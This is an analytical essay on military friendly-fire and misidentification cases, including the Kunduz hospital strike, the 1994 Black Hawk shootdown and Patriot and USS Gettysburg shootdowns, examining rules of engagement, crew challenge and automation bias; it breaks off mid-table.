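An American crew at Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, asked many questions but still fired on a hospital. In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an AC-130U gunship, a large aircraft that circles its target and fires from its side, was supporting US special forces in the city, which the Taliban had captured five days earlier. An Afghan special unit was about to raid an Afghan intelligence service building that the Americans believed the Taliban held. The gunship instead hit a trauma centre run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders).

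According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2015), the gunship took off 69 minutes early, so its crew missed the mission briefing and had no chart of protected sites. Headquarters emailed the hospital's location, but a communications failure on the aircraft kept it from arriving. The crew then moved away from the city to avoid a ground threat, which made the aircraft's sensors less accurate. When the crew entered the coordinates of the intelligence building, the camera pointed at a field. They searched for a likely compound and settled on the hospital, about 300 metres away.

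#### What the crew asked

The crew spoke to a joint terminal attack controller, a soldier who directs aircraft for the ground commander. When the navigator asked whether the large compound was the target, the controller said yes within 15 seconds, after the ground commander had checked with the Afghans. When the navigator reported nine men there, the controller answered that the Taliban held the compound, "so those 9 PAX [people] are hostile".

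The gunship then moved back over the city, where its sensors were more accurate. The same coordinates now led to a different compound, which was the real target. The television camera operator pointed this out and wanted to be "100% sure" before anyone declared people hostile. The navigator replied "Copy", and later told the controller only that the coordinates had led to a field.

The crew asked for a better description, and the controller mentioned an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side and the intelligence building did not, so the crew decided the hospital was the target.

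Next the controller asked the gunship to "soften" the target for the Afghans. The crew wasn't sure what that meant, so the pilot told the navigator to ask. The controller answered that the ground commander wanted the gunship to destroy "targets of all opportunity" that could get in the Afghans' way. The camera operator complained that the controller was being very vague.

When the controller later requested the attack, the navigator asked which ROE applied and was told it was a self-defence rule of the NATO mission. The navigator also asked whether the target was the T-shaped building. The controller said it was and cleared the crew to fire.

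The gunship's crew opened fire at 02:08, after watching the hospital for 68 minutes, and fired 211 rounds in half an hour. The investigators counted 30 dead and 37 wounded, but the death toll had risen to 42 by the time CENTCOM (2016) released their report, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels*.

Most of the crew's questions were sensible, but the crew was asking people who could not see the building. The controller and the ground commander were relying on Afghan descriptions and never told the crew. The crew never asked whether either of them could see the target, never gave the controller the coordinates of the compound on its screen, and never reported that it could see no weapons.

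#### Who could authorise the attack

The ground commander could call for fire to defend American troops and the Afghan forces they were protecting, but attacks to clear the way for a raid needed approval from the general commanding the NATO mission. "Soften the target" described the second kind, and the investigators concluded that the pilot, who commanded the aircraft, should have known that the ground commander could not approve it. The guns also could not be fired without the pilot's consent, and the pilot could have refused.

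The ground commander said he had heard heavy gunfire and believed the Afghan convoy was pinned down near its target. The gunship's sensors showed that the convoy was about nine kilometres away and that nobody was shooting at it. The investigators called his account implausible and found that he had wilfully violated the ROE. He and his troops had been fighting for days with little rest, and the investigators also found he was unsure which authorities he was operating under that night.

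| Rules | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| ROE | Neither the people at the hospital nor those at the intended target had committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent, so the self-defence rule did not apply |
| The NATO commander's tactical guidance | The ground commander declared people hostile on Afghan information alone, and ordered an attack that needed higher approval |
| Law of armed conflict | The ground commander and the pilot failed to distinguish a military target from a protected one, and the crew failed to take feasible precautions |

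The strike would have breached the ROE even if the gunship had hit the right building. The breach of the law concerned the steps the crew and the ground commander took to identify what they were attacking. The investigators also called the strike disproportionate, but they identified distinction as the critical issue because the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on lawful targets.

An officer who reviewed the gunship's recording with a military lawyer after the attack thought the crew had followed procedure, because it had confirmed the target and obtained the ground commander's authorisation. The crew had done both and had an answer to each question in the procedure, but it had not checked whether those answers matched what it could see.

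#### Why nobody stopped it sooner

One minute before firing, the gunship radioed the target's coordinates to a headquarters, which did not acknowledge them. At 02:19 an MSF representative telephoned a special operations headquarters to say the hospital was under attack. Staff there asked the gunship whether it was affecting the trauma centre "to the south". The crew said no because it did not know it was firing at the trauma centre.

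The investigators give both 02:25 and 02:33 as the time when that headquarters understood what was happening. The order to cease fire reached the aircraft at 02:38. A temporary halt at 02:19 would have had little downside, because the convoy was still kilometres away and the people in the compound were not firing.

### How people decide under time pressure

The gunship crew kept to its first identification for more than an hour, and Schmidt to his for about four minutes. *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (Kaempf, Klein and colleagues, 1996) helps explain why. It reconstructed 14 air-defence incidents with experienced US Navy officers who had to judge whether approaching aircraft were hostile. It classed roughly 95 per cent of 78 decisions about what to do as recognition, meaning that the officer saw the situation as a familiar type and took the usual action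 without comparing alternatives.

Experts recognise a situation quickly, and their first idea is often good. But if they mistake it for a different situation, they take the usual action for the wrong one just as quickly. The Canadian board thought expectation had played a significant part in Schmidt's mistake, since he saw an artillery piece where there were only soldiers on foot. The naval study relied on people's accounts of their own decisions, so it is better evidence of how they thought they decided than of how often they were right.

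A second crew member ought to catch such errors. In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board published a review of 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990, all involving crew error, and identified 302 errors. In 31 of the accidents, someone had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's mistake. The review covered only flights that ended in accidents, so it cannot show how often challenges succeed. Its findings may also not apply to crews under fire, since it studied only airline crews.

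At Kunduz, the camera operator challenged the identification, but the discussion ended with the reply "Copy". At Tarnak Farms, Umbach's reminder about friendly troops also needed a proper answer. A crew could adopt the rule that a doubt about the target stops the attack until someone resolves it aloud.

### Whose judgement to trust

Schmidt trusted his own judgement too much when he put his reading of some flashes in the dark above an instruction to hold fire. But his controller knew no more about the firing range than he did, so the only reason to obey was that waiting was safer.

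At Kunduz, the crew deferred to the controller about who was hostile, although it had watched the compound for an hour and seen nobody behave like a fighter. It had also trusted its own judgment too much when it chose a compound that looked right over the correct coordinates.

Both crews would have done better to give more weight to their doubts than to their certainty. If a crew doubts the target and can safely wait, that doubt is reason enough to hold fire, and the crew needs nobody's permission. If it believes the target is hostile, it should get support for that belief from someone with independent information, unless it is in immediate danger.

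The strongest objection comes from troops on the ground, who may die while a crew hesitates. In the days before the hospital attack, aircraft had carried out 13 strikes at Kunduz to defend the ground force and its partners, some of whom could have died if crews had demanded certainty each time. A crew therefore has to weigh its doubts against the danger of waiting. On the night of the attack, the gunship had recently refuelled and its crew could see that the convoy was safe, so they had time to wait.

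In both cases the missing information was a set of coordinates. Schmidt sent no coordinates for the flashes until after the bombing, and his estimate was off by at least five nautical miles. The gunship's crew sent the hospital's coordinates only a minute before firing, to a headquarters that did not reply. Misunderstandings between crews and ground forces have caused other deaths, including those of five American soldiers and an Afghan soldier in a B-1B bomber strike in June 2014, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation report findings released* (2014). A crew that has time can reduce the danger by reading out the coordinates of the point its sensor is aimed at and holding fire until someone with a list of friendly and protected sites has checked them and read them back.

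## How mismatched orders led to the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The F-15 pilots, like the pilots at Tarnak Farms, did not know that friendly forces were in the area. This was partly because the fighter and helicopter crews were working from orders that had stopped matching more than two years earlier.

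Both crews belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which the United States and its partners had started in April 1991 to protect Kurdish refugees from the Iraqi government. The coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. Inside this no-fly zone, it set up a smaller security zone that Iraqi troops could not enter. The fighters and the Army's Black Hawks flew from separate bases in Turkey, the fighters from Incirlik and the Black Hawks from Diyarbakir. The Black Hawks flew mostly to a liaison headquarters at Zakhu, just inside Iraq. An AWACS radar aircraft was supposed to track both the fighters and the helicopters.

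Eflein, an Air Force lawyer, reconstructs the morning of the shootdown from the Air Force accident investigation board's report in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* (1998). Leveson, a safety engineer, does the same in *Engineering a Safer World*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:36 | The AWACS takes off with a crew on its first mission of the deployment |
| 05:22 | The Black Hawks leave Diyarbakir for Zakhu |
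| 06:35 | The F-15s leave Incirlik to search the no-fly zone for Iraqi aircraft |
| 06:54 | The Black Hawks leave Zakhu for Irbil, much deeper in the zone, and tell the AWACS where they are going |
| 07:20 | The F-15s enter the zone |
| 07:22 | The lead pilot reports a slow, low contact 40 nautical miles away; a controller on the AWACS sees nothing there |
| 07:28 | After a second report, each F-15 makes one pass, and the lead pilot identifies two Hinds, Russian-built attack helicopters that Iraq flew |
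| 07:30 | Each F-15 fires one missile and destroys a helicopter |

The lead pilot later told the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, that he had looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds. The wingman looked for two or three, according to GAO's review, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997). The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on stub wings, which looked like a Hind's weapon mounts. When the lead pilot asked for confirmation, the wingman answered "tally two". The lead pilot took this as agreement, but the wingman said afterwards that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters.

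### A permission that depended on identification

Under the ROE, crews could destroy any Iraqi military aircraft north of the 36th parallel. Eflein classes this as a status-based rule, and the crew members who testified understood it that way. Neither F-15 pilot claimed self-defence. The helicopters were flying at about 130 knots, away from the security zone, and the lead pilot testified that he did not feel an imminent threat from them. The attack was therefore lawful under the ROE only if the pilots had identified the helicopters correctly.

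Crews had to identify unknown aircraft by any means available, including electronic queries, a closer look and a comparison with flight plans. The fighter pilots could not make that comparison for Army helicopters because nobody gave the pilots those flight plans.

When investigators asked the lead pilot why he had not spent longer gathering information, he replied that once he was sure the helicopters were Hinds, "the next step was to shoot them down". The ROE permitted him to attack but did not require it, so he could have followed the helicopters for several minutes without breaking any rule.

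### A plan for a headquarters that had closed

The task force's July 1991 operational plan made the commander of the ground forces responsible for fitting helicopter flights in Iraq into the daily flying schedule. In September 1991 the US European Command withdrew most of the ground troops, closed that commander's headquarters and asked the task force for a new supporting plan. According to Leveson, staff began a revision that year, but the accident board found no evidence that they had finished it.

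The job of coordinating helicopters therefore remained assigned to a post that no longer existed. The air commander formally had tactical control of the Black Hawks, which includes authority to direct their movements, but the commander's director of operations did not think he was responsible for them inside the no-fly zone. The task force's operations officer did not know that matching Army helicopters with available fighters was part of his job. Many people in the operation came to think the helicopters were not really part of it.

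The airspace control order (ACO) of 12 December 1993 drew largely on the old plan. It kept helicopters below 400 feet and fighters above 10,000 feet, but otherwise gave little guidance on Army helicopters. It also barred every aircraft from the no-fly zone until fighters had searched it. On 14 April the Black Hawks had been in the zone for about an hour when the fighters arrived.

Accounts differ on why the helicopters did not follow the rule that fighters enter first. In testimony that Eflein cites, helicopter pilots and AWACS crew members said they had not known that the rule applied to helicopters. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, report that the helicopters had an official exception because they flew to Zakhu so often, but that nobody had told the fighter pilots. In either case, the fighter pilots relied on a rule that the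 helicopters were not following. The lead pilot testified that he expected no friendly aircraft because the ACO required the fighters to enter first, so he was using a rule about the order of entry to judge who was friendly.

### "As required"

The air tasking order (ATO) listed the Black Hawks as flying "as required", with no take-off time or route. In *Operation Provide Comfort*, GAO's testimony to Congress, Bowron (1998) attributes this entry to the helicopters' uncertain schedules. Fighter pilots flew with a summary of the ATO, called a flow sheet, on their knees. It left out the helicopters because "as required" gave pilots no usable information.

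The flight plan the Army filed for the trip did not list the route beyond Zakhu. It reached the task force's operations centre too late for the routine staff briefings, and nobody passed it on to the air schedulers or the AWACS.

The ACO already contained a better procedure for United Nations helicopters. Staff were to print their flights in plain language on the last page of the ATO and pass late changes by voice to the AWACS and the fighters. Extending this procedure to the Army's helicopters would have required no new equipment and very little work.

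### Two frequencies and two codes

The ACO required every aircraft in the no-fly zone to use the zone's radio frequency. The Black Hawks stayed on the frequency for aircraft travelling to and from the zone, as they usually did, and nobody on the AWACS told them to change. One AWACS controller therefore spoke to the helicopters while another spoke to the fighters. The Black Hawk crews could not hear the fighter pilots discussing them.

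Changing frequency might not have helped, because the F-15s' radios hopped between frequencies to avoid jamming and the Army helicopters' radios could not follow them. The ACO listed the types of aircraft for which fighters had to switch to an ordinary mode, but it omitted Black Hawks. Leveson and colleagues add that the task force commander remembered hearing that the helicopters used the other frequency for safety, because of their radios. Someone had worked around the equipment problem without changing the fighters' instructions to match.

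The electronic identification codes did not match either. Aircraft answered queries in several modes: Mode I was a general code shared by many aircraft, Mode II was unique to each aircraft, and Mode IV was encrypted. The Black Hawks were sending Mode I code 42, the code they used in Turkey, instead of code 52, which the ATO specified for the no-fly zone. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that this was routine and that nobody had ever corrected them. On the AWACS, the display of the senior director, who supervised the controllers, was even programmed to show an "H" when it detected the helicopters' code 42, so a helicopter crew that obeyed the ATO might have lost its label.

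The Mode I codes were mismatched, but the evidence does not show that the mismatch caused the shootdown. The accident board's president concluded that the wrong code explained why the F-15s received no Mode I reply, and Eflein repeats this, but GAO rejects it. An Air Force task force determined that the F-15s should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code, with the settings the pilots said they had used on some attempts. The AWACS was receiving replies in both modes at the time. The lead pilot also got a friendly Mode IV reply for about a second and then none, which nobody has explained.

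The AWACS crew had enough information to prevent the shootdown. A surveillance officer had put an arrow on the senior director's display at the helicopters' last known position, but it disappeared after 60 seconds when nobody acknowledged it. A controller removed the helicopters' label about a minute after the F-15s entered the zone. When the lead F-15 pilot made his second report, an AWACS controller answered "hits there", meaning a radar contact. According to Eflein, the controller may have had a friendly electronic return on the screen, for which the correct phrase was "paints there".

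### The officer the pilots did not call

The air commander's representative on the AWACS was a major or lieutenant colonel called the airborne command element. The second volume of the ACO required crews to report any unusual event to this officer as soon as possible, or to the AWACS crew if the officer was unavailable. Unusual events included any interception of an unidentified aircraft. Officials told GAO that the order was meant to slow engagements so that headquarters could check the facts.

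F-15 pilots had resisted the command element's authority a week earlier. Around 7 April, a different officer in that role heard two of them preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft. He judged that the aircraft was outside the no-fly zone and might be bait for a trap, so he told them to stop. They did not respond to several calls, and turned back only when he ordered them to return to their patrol point or to base. That evening, some F-15 pilots asked him whether he was a "combat player". At the next meeting of unit commanders, the director of operations told the F-15 representative that the command element's word was final.

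GAO could not establish whether the wingman in the shootdown, who commanded the F-15 squadron, had attended the meeting. Officials said all the fighter crews knew about the incident. But the reminder was spoken, so it left no text for later pilots to read, and the accident board never learned of it.

The board reviewed the written duty to report, but left it out of its report because the command element on 14 April had been listening to the interception anyway. It also cited testimony that the command element "had no decision-making authority", from a former air commander who had left the post several days before the shootdown. The director of operations, however, testified that he had delegated urgent decisions to the command elements, including the power to bring every aircraft home. Under the ACO, the command element could also stop fighters from attacking. GAO's account is more convincing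 on this point because it relies on the written order and the testimony of the officer who delegated the authority.

The command element on 14 April said he had not intervened because he did not think the pilots had committed to an attack, and their speed surprised him. GAO was unsure whether a direct call would have changed the outcome. The call would probably have taken time, but the pilots had plenty. The mission director on the ground said the fighters could have flown back to Turkey, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could cross the 36th parallel. Meanwhile, the command element could have asked the controllers around him, one of whom had spoken to the Black Hawks half an hour earlier, whether any friendly helicopters were flying.

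The ROE's permission to attack did not conflict with the ACO's duty to report, since a crew could report first and then attack. But the two were in different documents, which helps explain why two of the main accounts disagree about the ROE. Eflein considers the ROE dangerously broad because crews needed neither clearance from the AWACS nor a warning to the target. Leveson calls the ROE conservative, but counts the duty to report as part of them. A pilot who remembered only the ROE would have known about the permission to attack but not the duty to report, which was the main restraint on it.

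### Five explanations

The accident board issued its report in May 1994. Its president, Major General James Andrus, described a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force and ended with the lead pilot's mistake and the wingman's failure to admit that he had not identified the helicopters. In his opinion, which GAO reprinted, Andrus also concluded that the lead pilot had fired "within the specified ROE". That is hard to reconcile with his finding that the pilots were unlikely to see the helicopters' markings because both passes were too fast, too high or too distant. Eflein points out that the ROE required a positive identification, so pilots who had not made one were arguably outside them. The objection is even stronger for the wingman, who testified: "I did not identify them as hostile". The remedies that follow from the board's account are clearer guidance, better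 training and a single schedule for helicopters and jets.

GAO accepted the chain of events but thought the report should have said more about the pilots. Officials described a lack of discipline among F-15 crews, including near-collisions and unsafe refuelling. The task force commander also blamed rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only previous fighter kill and were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. That was his opinion, and nobody can prove what the pilots were thinking. GAO made no recommendations, but its findings support enforcing the duty to report and supervising the F-15s more closely. The commander had already asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff but had not been given one.

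Eflein argues that the ROE no longer fitted the mission. Iraqi helicopters had been harassing the Kurds in 1991, but by 1994 none had entered the zone since the ban began, and no Iraqi jet had entered since January 1993. Eflein argues that commanders should have reviewed status-based rules at set intervals, distinguished helicopters from jets, and required a call to headquarters when time allowed. Pilots over Bosnia already worked under different rules for helicopters and had to get radio permission before firing.

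Of all the changes these accounts suggest, Eflein's rule for helicopters is the only one that would have worked even after the pilots had mistaken the Black Hawks for Hinds. The pilots would have needed permission to attack a slow helicopter that was threatening nobody, which would have given someone time to check what the helicopters were. The rule would have carried some risk, because a real Hind might have used the delay to reach a village. But a fighter could have kept it in sight and attacked if it turned hostile.

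In *Friendly Fire*, Snook examines the shootdown at the level of the individual, the group and the whole organisation, and finds no single culprit. Snook's best-known idea is practical drift, the slow separation of what units do from what their written rules require. Each unit adapts a rule to suit its own work, which causes no trouble for months or years. This becomes dangerous when units meet and each assumes that the other still follows the original rule. The helicopters' frequency and code fit this description well, as does the early entry to Zakhu. On this account, stricter wording alone would have achieved little. Commanders needed to watch how units actually flew, then either enforce the rule or rewrite it for everyone.

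Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control. For each level, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff down to the cockpit, Leveson identifies what people had to prevent, what means they had, and why those means failed. One recurring fault is that parts of a system change at different times. The ground headquarters left but the plan stayed the same, and the Air Force replaced its radios before the Army did. Leveson would add checks that show commanders when a safeguard has stopped working.

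Such checks have to compare practice with the written orders. The operation already sent experienced staff on each new AWACS crew's first flight to explain how things were really done, and such staff were on board on 14 April. This helped new crews settle in but could also teach them the local habits that had caused the mismatch.

Snook and Leveson explain better than GAO why so many people lacked information they needed, but GAO gives the better explanation of why two pilots who had read the ACO attacked eight minutes after their first radar contact. Fuller schedules would probably have saved the helicopters despite the pilots' haste. More patience from the pilots might also have saved them, even with bad schedules.

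### Discipline and corrective measures

The military justice system considered the cases of 14 officers. A court-martial tried and acquitted one, the AWACS senior director. One officer received a reprimand as non-judicial punishment, nine received administrative letters, and three faced no action. The Air Force charged the wingman with dereliction of duty and negligent homicide, but dropped the charges after a hearing. The hearing officer thought the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered, which would have relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. Both pilots received reprimands.

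The officer who investigated the AWACS crew advised against homicide charges partly because the pilots' misidentification was an "unforeseeable" intervening act. Eflein thinks an accident of this kind was foreseeable under the ROE then in force. The two judgements are compatible, since commanders who review the rules may be able to foresee an accident that a controller on a first mission could not.

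In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force Chief of Staff added critical letters to the records of seven officers. He barred the two pilots from flying duties for three years, and three of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least three years. GAO found no evidence that senior officials had improperly influenced the cases, but it could not rule out such influence because the Department of Defense refused to let it interview the officers who had investigated and decided them.

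Commanders began fixing the mismatches the day after the shootdown. They restricted attacks on Iraqi helicopters and put the Black Hawks' flight times in the ATO. Every aircraft needed a confirmed Mode IV check before entering the zone. The Black Hawks got radios that could reach the fighters, and white stripes on their rotor blades. The task force also got the F-15 pilot it had been missing. The Air Force retrained and recertified all its AWACS crews by October 1994, and later increased the number of crews from 28 to 40.

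Some of these measures required money or equipment, but publishing flight times did not. A team that reviewed the operation in October 1995 made 166 further recommendations, which remain classified.

### What an auditor could have found beforehand

Most of the mismatches were visible to anyone who put two documents side by side.

| Documents to compare | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| The July 1991 plan and the September 1991 order | The plan gave helicopter coordination to a headquarters that the order closed |
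| The ACO and the record of helicopter flights | Fighters had to enter the zone first, but helicopters had flown to Zakhu on days when no fighters flew |
| The ACO's paragraph on United Nations helicopters and the ATO | United Nations flights were to appear in plain language; the Army's appeared "as required" |
| The ATO and the flow sheet | The flow sheet left out the helicopters |
| The ACO's radio list and the Army's equipment | The list omitted Black Hawks, which could not use the fighters' anti-jamming mode |
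| The ATO and the AWACS display settings | The display looked for code 42 where the ATO required code 52 |
| The ROE and intelligence reports | Crews could attack any Iraqi military aircraft on identification, although none had entered for 15 months |

Leveson and colleagues cite testimony that helicopter pilots had objected in October 1993 to friendly fighters locking radar onto them, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters. The lead F-15 pilot testified that the F-16 squadrons had asked for helicopter flight plans and received briefings, but the F-15 squadrons received none. His squadron had once intercepted a Russian aircraft that was missing from the squadron's flow sheet. The pilots identified it correctly, then complained that they should have known about it "before we shoot someone down".

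An auditor could have discovered that F-15 pilots were reluctant to call the command element by tracing one routine helicopter flight through every order down to the flow sheet, then questioning a helicopter pilot, a fighter pilot and an AWACS controller separately. The auditor would have asked each of them which frequency and code the helicopter should use, whether it could enter the area before the fighters, and whom a fighter pilot should call on finding it. Documents alone would not have shown the pilots' reluctance.

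## Misidentification and automated weapons in crowded airspace, 2003 to 2026

On 22 March 2003, an American missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing its two crew members. The aircrew and the battery crew were both following their rules. The Tornado was descending at the published speed and height. The battery's rules of engagement (ROE) let it fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, and its computer had classified the Tornado as one. The two sets of rules were compatible and seemed to conflict only because the battery had misidentified the jet, so deciding which ranked higher would not have saved it.

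The F-15 pilots who shot down the Black Hawks in 1994 misidentified them by eye. In several later cases, people relied partly on computers to identify what was flying towards them.

### The Tornado, March 2003

The battery used Patriot, a US Army system of radars, computers and surface-to-air missiles. Hawley, who worked on air defence for more than 35 years, much of that time as an Army psychologist, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

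Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, during the invasion of Iraq, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. A battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, so the computer's classification of a target affected who could decide to fire. The battery crew could fire without asking anyone because the computer showed an anti-radiation missile, whereas the decision to shoot down an aircraft would have belonged to someone else.

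The computer classified radar tracks by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether the object answered an electronic identification query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat in Iraq (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004).

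The crew queried the track and got no answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode I, which all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but loading them would have helped only if the fault had left that mode working.

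The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The crew believed a missile was coming straight at it and had about one minute to decide. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when the jet's flight path changed.

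CENTCOM concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within the ROE, and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the ROE but listed the ROE among the causes, because the rules did not stop a battery from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft. The British criticism is more useful for preventing another shootdown, since another crew following the same rules with the same display could repeat the mistake.

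The planners who wrote the return procedure had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach. A separate procedure covered aircraft whose identification equipment had failed, but crews could use it only if they knew about the failure. The head of RAF Strike Command therefore recommended that every aircraft exchange an identification query and reply with a controller after take-off. He also wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every type of failure.

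### The Navy F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted targets checked a second time before Patriot fired again. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

According to Hawley, this safeguard failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The subordinate batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

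The official finding is less detailed. CENTCOM concluded that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but its summary did not explain the misidentification, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley's earlier Army report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), also describes the jet as misclassified. If the track instead belonged to no real object, better criteria for telling aircraft from missiles might not have helped. Hawley's 2017 account is personal, but it explains how an order to prepare could become an order to fire.

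An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want anyone punished either.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This seems to contradict the American rule protecting unit self-defence from local restrictions. The best argument for the ban is that a battery that could not reliably tell a friendly jet from a missile had no sound basis for judging that it was under attack. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so Hawley considers that the ban removed Patriot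 from combat. No more ballistic missiles came that needed intercepting, so the ban's effect on missile defence was never tested.

### Why crews trusted Patriot

Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. In the 2007 report, Hawley found that developers had not fully fixed the problem in software upgrades and that operators' training did not cover it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, its users had come to believe that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Trainers drilled crews in routines more than in judging doubtful tracks, and units often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

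The Army had identified part of this problem by July 2003. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army said Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to follow everything else in the air.

Hawley calls the result automation bias, meaning unwarranted reliance on what an automated system recommends. There is strong evidence that the Army trained crews to trust Patriot, but it is less clear that a more sceptical crew would have held fire on the Tornado, because it would have had the same minute to decide, the same missing reply and the same poor communications. Scepticism would have helped most if it had made the crew wait for the track to change.

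The number of friendly aircraft also made mistakes more likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. If it misclassified one in 1,000, more than four-fifths would be false. A system can therefore classify almost every aircraft correctly even though many of the tracks it labels as missiles are aircraft. In practice, two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units hit friendly aircraft.

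The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, supported by changes to software, displays and training. It also recommended safe return corridors and a proper repair of Mode IV identification, which had performed "very poorly" in the war. Exercises had already revealed the problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Human pilots made a similar mistake in the same war, when a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy missile system.

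Hawley doubts that more human control will work unless operators become much more skilled. A general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert for that long, and an inadequately trained crew may approve whatever the system recommends. The Army later added checks to firing decisions and taught trainees to question classifications, but by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened their training. Hawley warned about these problems in 1992, so he has some interest in showing that he was right, but the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions.

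### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected. The second passed about 100 feet from the other jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The US Navy released a heavily redacted version of its investigation a year later. The official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up firmly enough to stop someone else's mistake. Press reports quote more of the investigation.

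#### What the ship's systems showed

The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, were attacking the strike group that night. The strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones, and had reports of more drones, a US official told The War Zone (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

Gettysburg's systems showed the returning jets as "unknown", and the team in its combat information centre took them for cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). At about the same time, the ship's identification equipment was malfunctioning, a helicopter landing had reduced its radar coverage, the surveillance aircraft overhead had radar problems, and the watch was changing over.

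The Link 16 data link had failed from about 18:00 to just after 21:00. It had been back for more than two hours when the shooting began at 23:25, but investigators found that its performance had been degraded for weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that people on watch still believed both Link 16 and the identification equipment were working. They therefore had no particular reason to suspect a fault when an aircraft gave no friendly reply.

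They also thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The captain had reason to be careful, because he had earlier been surprised to learn that strike jets were being sent to defend the group and had called his superiors about it. Asking the carrier how many jets were still in the air would have tested the belief.

Gettysburg was responsible for the strike group's air defence but took no part in planning that night's strike on Yemen. Members of its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise to two days.

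#### What the rules allowed

The best public description of the rules in force is unofficial. It comes from Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, which Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this type, wrote before the Navy released its findings. By his account, the ships were under orders to shoot anything "not positively identified as friendly", which is much like weapons free status.

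Such an order depends heavily on identification equipment. If the equipment fails to register replies, every friendly jet becomes a possible target. According to Eyer, the missile system sends an encrypted query before each shot and will not fire if it receives a friendly reply, but a software fault sometimes held up those replies inside the ship. The same fault that had made the jets look unknown could therefore also cause this safeguard to fail.

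#### Who noticed

The investigation found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The official findings identify some of these people by role, and Eyer describes others.

| Person | What they knew or did | Source |
|---|---|---|
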